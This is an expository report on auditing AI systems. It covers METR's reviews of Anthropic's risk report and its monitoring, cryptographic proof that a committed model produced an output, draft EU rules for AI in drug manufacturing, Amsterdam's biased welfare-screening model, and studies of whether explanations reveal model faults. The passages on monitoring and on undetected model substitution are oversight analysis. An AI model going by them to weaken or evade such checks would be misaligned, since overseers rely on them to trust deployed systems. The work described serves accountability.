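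The withheld examples did not change the rating, but they weakened one of the reasons for it, which was the monitoring. This matters for the next model because limited abilities protect people only until those abilities grow, whereas good monitoring might continue to help. Someone who had read only the public version could have agreed with the rating but trusted the monitoring too much.

In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR much more this time, including the private report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

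*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the report said about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version stated that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public wording fits 1.3 as well as it fits 1.97, so a reader of that version could not tell which was closer.

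The public can't retrace METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

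Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access like an employee's and compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. In response, Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that the AI safety evaluator METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to serve as a check on it. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October.

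Gyges's best point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank supervisor's access comes from the law, so the bank can't end it after an unwelcome finding. But access without legal force can still be useful. Both reviews contained criticisms that a reader of the public report could not have made with the same confidence. An earlier review had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

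### Proof that a confidential model was used

Even a reviewer with full access may not know whether customers receive the model under review. A provider could send some requests to a cheaper model whose answers might look just as competent. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic way to detect this, using a prototype called FlashProve.

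The provider publishes a commitment, a piece of data that ties the provider to one exact set of model weights without revealing them. The provider then issues an answer with a proof that the committed model produced that answer. The reviewer checks such proofs while testing the model, and a customer later checks other proofs against the same commitment, neither needing to see the weights. If both checks succeed, the customer is using the model that the reviewer tested.

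Anthropic and its academic and industry partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
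| Size of one proof, for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 18.8 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 to 21 seconds on ordinary processors |
| Computing needed, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much per graphics processor, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

Proofs take so much computing that few companies would prove every answer, but an auditor may need only a sample. Suppose the call centre's vendor secretly used a cheaper model to score 5 percent of calls. If the auditor picked 60 calls at random after the vendor had delivered the scores, the chance that the cheaper model had scored at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The vendor could not produce a valid proof for that call. Checking 60 proofs would take around 20 minutes. At 10,000 calls a day, proving 60 of a month's 300,000 would add about 1.4 percent to the vendor's computing, if the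 calls were of similar length and the vendor could repeat each run exactly.

The software needs auditing too. Its designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's main security properties and to write one of the two verifiers. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

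A valid proof also leaves most of an auditor's questions unanswered. It would show that the committed grader produced the 82 from a given transcript but, like a hash chain, it can't show that the transcript is accurate. It also can't show that the checklist is fair or that the grader's written reasons are faithful.

Such a proof would have been more useful in CK's case, because the doubt there was about which calculation had produced the result. Proving the output of a credit formula with a few factors should also take far less computation than proving a language model's output. If D&B had committed to its formula before scoring her, it could have kept the formula secret and still proved which score came from it. CK could then have asked for the same kind of proof for the result the operator received.

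## How quality units check AI in medicine manufacturing

In a medicine factory, the first person to check an AI system usually works for the company that runs it. American rules require each drug manufacturer to have a quality unit, a department that can reject a batch, a raw material or a written procedure. *Private Label Skin Care Inc* (2025), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), states that when a company outsources production, its own quality unit must still approve or reject the contractor's work, including the release of batches.

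Like other internal checkers, a quality officer has good access but limited independence, because every rejected batch costs the employer money. Government inspectors provide an outside check by reviewing the unit's records later. The officer therefore has to decide whether a system is good enough and record enough evidence for an inspector to challenge that decision.

The most detailed guide to this work is *Annex 22*, a six-page draft addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules that went out for consultation in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. Of the draft's 33 numbered clauses, 15 deal with test data and testing, two with explanations and two with confidence.

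### Deciding what counts as good enough

Suppose a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug, and a model accepts or rejects each vial from a photograph. Before anyone tests the model, an expert in the filling process has to describe the model's purpose and the images it will receive, including rare ones. The expert also divides the images into subgroups where that makes sense, such as cracks, floating particles and loose caps. An inspector can later compare this description with what the factory fills.

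Next, the expert sets the acceptance criteria, for example that the camera must catch at least 99 percent of defective vials. The company has to approve them before testing starts, because a team that has already seen a result of 97 percent can easily convince itself that 97 percent is enough.

The criteria must also require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If the factory's human inspectors catch 99.5 percent of cracked vials, a target of 99 percent would let more cracked vials through. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace. These organisations need to test their human inspectors first.

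The test vials must be ones that were not used to train the model. Under the draft, the model's developers should never have had access to the test data, and the company should log who opens the data and how many times it uses them. The rule also covers physical objects, so a cracked vial used in training generally can't be used for testing. Several experts may have to confirm independently that each vial labeled defective really is defective.

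### Why the test needs 299 defective vials

The draft requires a test set large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number. The officer can calculate one. If the camera catches exactly 99 percent of defects, the chance that it catches n defective vials in a row is 0.99ⁿ. The officer wants a test that a camera this good or worse would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

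The factory therefore needs 299 defective vials, and the camera has to catch every one. The officer can then state with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 99 percent of such defects. The table shows how the number of vials needed changes with the target and the number of misses allowed.

| Target | Vials needed, no misses allowed | Vials needed, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
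| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A camera that catches 99.5 percent of defects, comfortably above the target, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 vials without a miss. A manufacturer might sensibly choose the larger test with one miss allowed, but it has to choose in advance. If the camera misses one of the 299 and the team only then decides to allow one miss, the result supports a claimed detection rate of only about 98.4 percent.

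Repeating the test until the camera passes is no better. If the factory tries ten versions that each fall just short of 99 percent, with a fresh set of 299 vials each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. An inspector who sees only the final report would see a perfect score, and would need the company's log of how often it ran the test to find the other nine attempts.

The draft also applies the size requirement to each subgroup. If only 20 of the 299 vials have loose caps, catching all 20 shows only that the camera catches at least 86 percent of loose caps. Showing that it catches at least 99 percent of each of three defect types takes 897 defective vials. A factory where one vial in 1,000 is defective would have to inspect nearly 900,000 to collect that many. Generating artificial images would be quicker, but the draft advises against it unless the company can fully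 justify it.

Even catching 897 defects doesn't measure how often the camera rejects good vials. A camera that rejected every vial would pass, so the plan needs a second criterion that limits how many good vials the camera may reject.

### What a heat map adds

The draft requires the system to record the features that contributed to each decision it makes during testing, using heat maps or attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME where they apply. A heat map colours the parts of a photograph that most influenced the model's decision. Someone must review the recorded features before the company approves the test results.

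Suppose the officer looks at the heat map for one rejected vial and sees a bright patch over the crack. This is reassuring about that vial, but it doesn't show how many cracked vials the camera would miss. Even a thousand such heat maps of rejected vials wouldn't provide that estimate, because the missed vials are among those the camera accepted.

The heat map can, however, reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the count. For example, a technician might have photographed all 299 defective vials in a blue tray and all the good ones in a grey tray. The model could score 299 out of 299 by recognising the tray and then fail on the production line, where every tray is grey. If the bright patches sit on the tray instead of the glass, the officer knows that the perfect score isn't evidence that the model can detect defects. Reviewing the heat maps is therefore a useful check on the test, but can't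 replace it.

The draft requires these records only during testing, so an inspector who asks months later why the camera rejected a particular vial might find no heat map for it.

### Confidence and "undecided"

The draft also requires the system to log, where possible, the model's confidence in each test result. The experts have already labelled the test vials, so the officer can use the log to check calibration, although the draft doesn't mention this check. Without it, a model could assign 0.99 confidence to every vial and still satisfy the clause.

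Confidence scores are useful mainly because they let a system mark a result as "undecided," which the draft says companies should consider when confidence is very low. On a line that fills 100,000 vials a day, an undecided rate of 1 percent means inspecting 1,000 vials a day by hand.

An undecided option also complicates the acceptance criteria. If the camera rejects 290 of the 299 defective vials and marks the other nine as undecided, it has accepted no defective vials, but it hasn't caught them all either. The test plan has to specify how to count those nine. If they count as caught, the company is relying on its human inspectors to reject them and needs evidence that the inspectors would have found the defects.

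### After the model goes live

Before production starts, the company puts the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control, which means it must document every change and assess whether to repeat the test. This includes changes to the objects in front of the camera. If a new supplier's glass is slightly greener, the 299 test vials no longer represent the vials the model inspects, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

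The draft also calls for regular monitoring of the model's performance and inputs, because some changes are unplanned. A lamp that dims over several months could do as much damage as a bad software update. To check for such changes, the factory might run 20 known defective vials past the camera on every shift. If the catch rate had fallen to 90 percent, the system would miss at least one vial on 88 percent of shifts. At 97 percent, it would do so on 46 percent of shifts, so the officer needs results from many shifts to notice small declines.

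Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case in which monitoring found an error that individual reviews had missed. A client of the consultant Sachin Bhandari used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. Bhandari and the client then sorted several months of ratings by site and found that one site had never received a rating above medium. The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products and relied on words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. Some of its deviations should have been rated high risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

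### People as a substitute for testing

The draft lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The company must then describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output.

Bhandari thinks validating the reviewer is harder than validating the software, because most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. The required sample size supports his view. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer catches at least 99 percent of the model's mistakes, the company needs to test the reviewer on 299 mistakes, and the reviewer must catch them all. If the company holds the reviewer to the same standard as the camera, it needs just as large a sample.

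Drapeau suggests testing reviewers on specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. He would qualify each reviewer for one system, one version and one task, and reassess them when the system, version or task changes. This would take a lot of work, but it would give inspectors evidence to examine besides a signature.

### Why the draft excludes language models

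The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI, including language models, in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may use it for other work if qualified staff make sure the output is suitable.

The reasoning is that a test result should still hold later, which is harder to show when a model can give different answers to the same question. But identical outputs are a poor measure of safety, as Han found with the credit model that approved everyone. Drapeau also points out that drug companies already validate biological tests whose results vary, by measuring the variation and setting limits on it.

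Drapeau's stronger argument is that language models strain four of the draft's other controls:

| Control | Problem with a language model |
|---|---|
| Independent test data | The company can't inspect what the vendor trained the model on |
| Recorded features | A written explanation is more output, and may not describe what produced the answer |
| Confidence threshold | Fluent text can have a high probability and be false |
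| Change control | The vendor can alter a hosted model without the company noticing |

These problems aren't equally severe. Drapeau says the independence of test data can't be proved, but the draft allows a company to collect its test data after training has finished. Deviation reports written last week can't have been in the training data of a model that the vendor froze last year, although very similar reports might have been. The confidence problem is worst when the model writes free text. If it only chooses between "accept" and "reject", the company can test its calibration, as it would for the camera.

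Change control is the most serious difficulty, because without it all the other evidence may apply to a model that the vendor has since replaced. A company can ask for a fixed version and notice of changes in its contract, or run a model on its own computers, but a company that rents the latest model has neither protection.

### Industry's objections and EMA's response

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) wanted the annex to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical work if a company can justify them based on their risk. It argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude because risk is a matter of degree. It also said the draft doesn't explain what a "direct" impact is.

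That last objection is hard to answer. A camera that rejects vials clearly has a direct impact, but it is unclear whether a language model that writes a cleaning procedure for a manager to approve does. Under the draft, the answer determines whether the company may use the model at all.

ISPE also said that the draft sets too many rules for how companies should work. It proposed cutting most of the section on independent test data and keeping only the principle. This would make an inspector's job harder, because an inspector can check a log of who opened the test data but not a bare assertion that the data were independent. ISPE has a better case against reviewing every output, and prefers software that flags anomalies for experts. Bhandari's example supports this case, because the team had approved every output without noticing the fault.

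EMA has taken the criticism seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' group, reported in April 2026 that a main theme of the comments was that the annex shouldn't ban particular technologies outright (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). Cuddy told O'Connell (2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*) that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact and how to reduce its risks, rather than on whether its output is deterministic.

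EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page lists the workshop's questions, which include how reliably "guardrails" can catch fabricated data, what evidence would prove it, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. The first day was open to the public. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from three industry associations. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

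The annex was still a draft in November 2026, and no final version has appeared since. In February, EMA expected to publish it by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from June put publication in early 2027. The draft is the only published text, and it bans language models in critical work, though the final version may drop the ban.

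### The Purolea warning letter

American inspectors have dealt with a company that used generative AI without adequate checks. In October 2025 they spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The company told them it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, the documents that define what a product must contain and how staff must make it.

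FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the warning letter that followed on 2 April, says that a company using AI this way must review the documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules. Purolea had not done so. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which doesn't mention AI but makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.

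The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. According to the letter, the company said it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent "never told you it was required".

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the FDA's warning letter as the first to cite a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. Earlier warning letters involving AI concerned whether a product was a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

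Purolea had many problems besides its use of AI. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building. The company released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Purolea would probably have failed its inspection even if people had written its documents, so the case is weak evidence of how dangerous AI-written specifications are, though it shows much more clearly whom the FDA holds responsible for them.

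The documents were in plain English, but the AI had left out validation, and no explanation of its output would have fixed that. A reviewer who only read the documents closely could have made the same mistake as the owner. To catch the omission, the quality unit had to start from the regulations and check that the documents covered each requirement.

Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, the FDA requires an authorised person in its quality unit to review and clear every output. The FDA therefore allows a language model to draft a drug specification as long as the quality unit checks it. The EU draft could forbid the same use even with that check, if an inspector decides that a specification has a direct impact on product quality.

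## Whether explanations reveal a faulty system

A model that screens welfare applications is harder to test than a factory camera that checks glass vials for cracks, because whether an application deserves an investigation is partly a matter of judgement. The city of Amsterdam spent years building such a model, called Smart Check. It chose a type of model that people can read, consulted outside experts, and opened the system to journalists who had exposed similar ones elsewhere. The model still treated groups of applicants unequally in live use, and the city dropped it. Because so much about Smart Check is public, it is a good case for studying what an explanation contributes when a system is faulty.

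### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening instead of caseworkers, so that investigators would visit fewer people and find errors more often.

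Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the type of model whose listed contributions add up exactly to its score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that audited the model, points out two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so if staff had judged foreigners more harshly, the model would learn to do the same. More than half of the training cases also carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7 percent of people. An auditor who read the finished model would find neither problem,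 because its contributions describe only how it calculates a score.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

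Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. They erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### One model, opposite verdicts

Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of how the first model treated non-Dutch and Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group did the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
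| False positive share | How much of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Of those who warranted no investigation, how many did it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, how many warranted no investigation? | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three look bad for non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth looks bad for Dutch ones. To see how the figures fit together, it helps to work backwards from them to 10,000 people in each group:

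| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation warranted | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Flagged wrongly | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Missed | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Correctly left alone | 2,261 | 3,928 |

The model wrongly flagged 1,768 non-Dutch applicants. Those same 1,768 people are 17.68 percent of all 10,000, a third of the 5,304 it flagged, and 43.88 percent of the 4,029 who warranted no investigation.

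A critic and a defender of the model can draw opposite conclusions from correct figures. The critic can say that non-Dutch people with clean applications had a 44 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for Dutch people with clean applications, the kind of disparity ProPublica found in COMPAS. The defender can reply that flags were right two times in three for non-Dutch applicants but only three times in five for Dutch applicants, so the model was too quick to suspect the Dutch.

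They can both be right because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of each group's applications that warranted investigation. In the second table, the base rate is 59.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47.0 percent for Dutch ones. Caseworkers normally flagged only 7 percent of applications, so the sample must have contained an unusually high share of suspicious cases, and these rates shouldn't be applied to all applicants. The gap between the groups also depends on the judgement of the people who labelled the cases. If they were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, that explains part of the gap.

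### What the impossibility result says

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear an equal burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as a measure of efficiency rather than of harm to vulnerable groups. That choice rules out equality on another measure, because:

false positive rate = false positive share / (1 − base rate)

If the city had brought the false positive share to 15 percent in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 15 / 40.3 = 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 15 / 53.0 = 28 percent for Dutch applicants. When the shares are equal, the two groups' rates can match only if their base rates match or the model flags nobody wrongly.

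A better-known version, which Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 in a paper on COMPAS, brings in the false discovery rate (FDR) and the catch rate, the share of warranted cases that the model flags:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × catch rate

For non-Dutch applicants this gives 1.482 × 0.5 × 0.592 = 0.439, as in the first table. If the model had had the same FDR and catch rate for Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would still have been only 26 percent, because their lower base rate means there are fewer people to catch and more who shouldn't be flagged.

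The impossibility result is therefore that when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, these measures can't all be equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports goes further and compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. That doesn't follow. Suppose a better model made half as many wrong flags and missed half as many cases in each group. All four gaps would shrink:

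| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 |

The trade-off becomes hard to avoid when a developer can't make the model more accurate and can only shift its errors from one group to another. This is roughly what happened in Amsterdam, where the gap in the false discovery rate grew after the city corrected the false positives.

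### The correction and the pilot

The city's correction, called reweighting, changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the rest. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

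Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the reweighting correction, which was not designed to help them, widened the difference. The city later said its own analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

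Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low for live use because so many of the training cases were suspicious. The first model's rates for Dutch applicants show how much the share of suspicious cases can matter. It flagged 44 percent of those who warranted investigation and 26 percent of those who did not. Among 1,000 people of whom half warrant investigation, that means 222 correct flags and 129 wrong ones. With the same model and explanations, 1,000 people of whom only 70 warrant investigation would receive 31 correct flags and about 240 wrong ones, so nearly nine flags in ten would be mistakes.

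Raising the threshold would have fixed the excess of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22 percent. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women (invented numbers), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing. The city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating, he said, and only more data could have settled it.

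### What exposed the faults

Comparisons of outcomes between groups exposed all of these problems. These comparisons require each person's flag, group, and result from a proper check, but not a readable model.

The 15 contributions could have raised suspicions. An auditor who saw that having many past addresses raised the score might have asked whether migrants move more often. But the auditor would still have needed outcome data to learn whether the model wrongly flagged migrants, and would have been very unlikely to guess from a list of assets and addresses that the errors would later fall on women. Even after the pilot, when it could inspect the whole model, Lighthouse Reports could not say with confidence why the model's performance had got worse.

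Amsterdam's openness, by contrast, helped a great deal, because it allowed tests that revealed the problem with parents. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting to get comparable material from other authorities. Rotterdam told its reporters that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam handed over its code and documents at once. Data protection law stopped it from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and gave the journalists the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports describes this as the first such arrangement it knows of. The tests covered eight demographic groupings and three datasets, before and after reweighting.

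The journalists acknowledge weaknesses in this arrangement. The city could have sent them false figures, though they saw no sign of this, and the totals largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not meant to publish. The city also could not fully reproduce its own work, which is more worrying. It could not recreate the split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall picture was the same.

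Totals also limit what an outsider can check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against women with a migration background. Separate tables for nationality and gender can't show whether it does. Someone has to request a table that combines the two, and its figures prove less as the groups get smaller.

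The public record was less reliable than the audit. The pilot contradicted two claims in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a government list of algorithms: that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picks out applications better than staff do. The entry now marks the system as out of use, but it still included both claims when the city last changed it in September 2025.

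Independent tests of working systems are still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that there is plenty of research on such systems but that few outsiders have evaluated one in operation.

After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Caseworkers can give reasons for any decision, but their reasons hadn't revealed this bias, just as the model's hadn't revealed its own.

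### Experiments on readers of explanations

Nobody in Amsterdam measured whether studying the model's contributions helped people notice its mistakes. Several experiments have tested this elsewhere.

In the best-known study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers chose the last apartments so that the model would misprice them. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it far too high.

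People who saw a short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they corrected the model's inflated price for an unusual apartment less than people who didn't see the formula. A second experiment with 750 new people gave the same result. In a third, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but a line of text warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms nearly removed it. The researchers concluded that the formula had probably overloaded people with detail, so that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

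However, the same study also contains a good argument for readable models. The researchers knew how to choose a case the model would get wrong because they had read the formula and seen that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms. They admit that this would have been harder with an opaque model. An expert looking for weaknesses made good use of the formula, but members of the public judging one apartment after another did not.

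Whether an explanation reveals a fault also depends on whether readers know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted false clues. They tested three types of explanation: attributions, human-understandable concepts, and the training images that had most influenced the model. None was effective when the user didn't know the clue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a false clue that the model wasn't using. A quality officer could spot a blue tray on a heat map of a vial, but would probably miss a slight blur in the photograph.

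*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some of these methods may work after all, and proposed a way to compare them on this task. The dispute over which methods can pick up an unknown clue gives an auditor little reason to rely on any single one.

An explanation can also reassure people when it shouldn't, even if every statement in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7 percent, lower than the 94.8 percent it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass. They showed its predictions for eight candidates to 83 people recruited online. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model.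 Another group also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and details of similar candidates.

People with all the extra material agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. They also rated it more trustworthy than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than among people who saw more, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

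Correll and colleagues deliberately left out a list of the features the model used, the one thing that would have revealed the model's fault. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about complete explanations, but it does resemble the situation of a regulator who receives a thick file from a company that chose its contents.

### Evidence from professionals

Members of the public may be poor at this work. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, recruited 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and card payments. For each case they saw the model's score, and usually a bar chart and short reasons derived from one of eight versions of SHAP. They decided whether the case was risky and stated how sure they were.

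| Version of SHAP | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 |

The figures compare each version against giving no explanation, so 1 means no difference. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but the first three in the table made people substantially more confident. Participants also made mistakes far more often on cases where the model's score was badly off. Some of those cases must be hard for anyone, but they are also the ones where a reviewer is most needed.

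The study can't rule out a modest benefit. For the mean baseline, the margin of error for the accuracy odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If reviewers without explanations were right 70 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 78 percent, which would be a useful gain for a company. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, so they had no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't help. They also found that the usual technical tests of explanations, including tests of how well they match the model, did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

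Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) found in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations changed how fair people thought a system was. These perceptions were related to how often people followed the system's recommendations, but the explanations didn't help them tell when the recommendations were correct.

Fraud analysts judge one case at a time, while auditors have weeks to examine a whole system and a mandate to find its faults. The apartment researchers' own use of their formula suggests that auditors might do much better.

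Some experiments found that explanations helped. In *Explaining Models* (2019), explanations of individual cases showed differences in fairness more clearly than general descriptions of the model. In a small test in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people rated how much a hate-speech detector seemed to rely on racial bias, and with some types of explanation their ratings closely tracked the detector's measured unfairness. These people knew which fault to look for, and the evidence for it was in the text they were shown. Smart Check's reviewers had neither advantage, because nationality wasn't among the system's inputs.

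*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that parole decisions benefited from a chart showing the model's overall bias and how much each feature contributed to it. The researchers had no access to the COMPAS model, so they generated the charts with random numbers. The result suggests that people respond usefully when someone tells them that a model is biased and in which direction. Someone would first have to identify the bias, probably by comparing outcomes between groups.

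### The case for readable models

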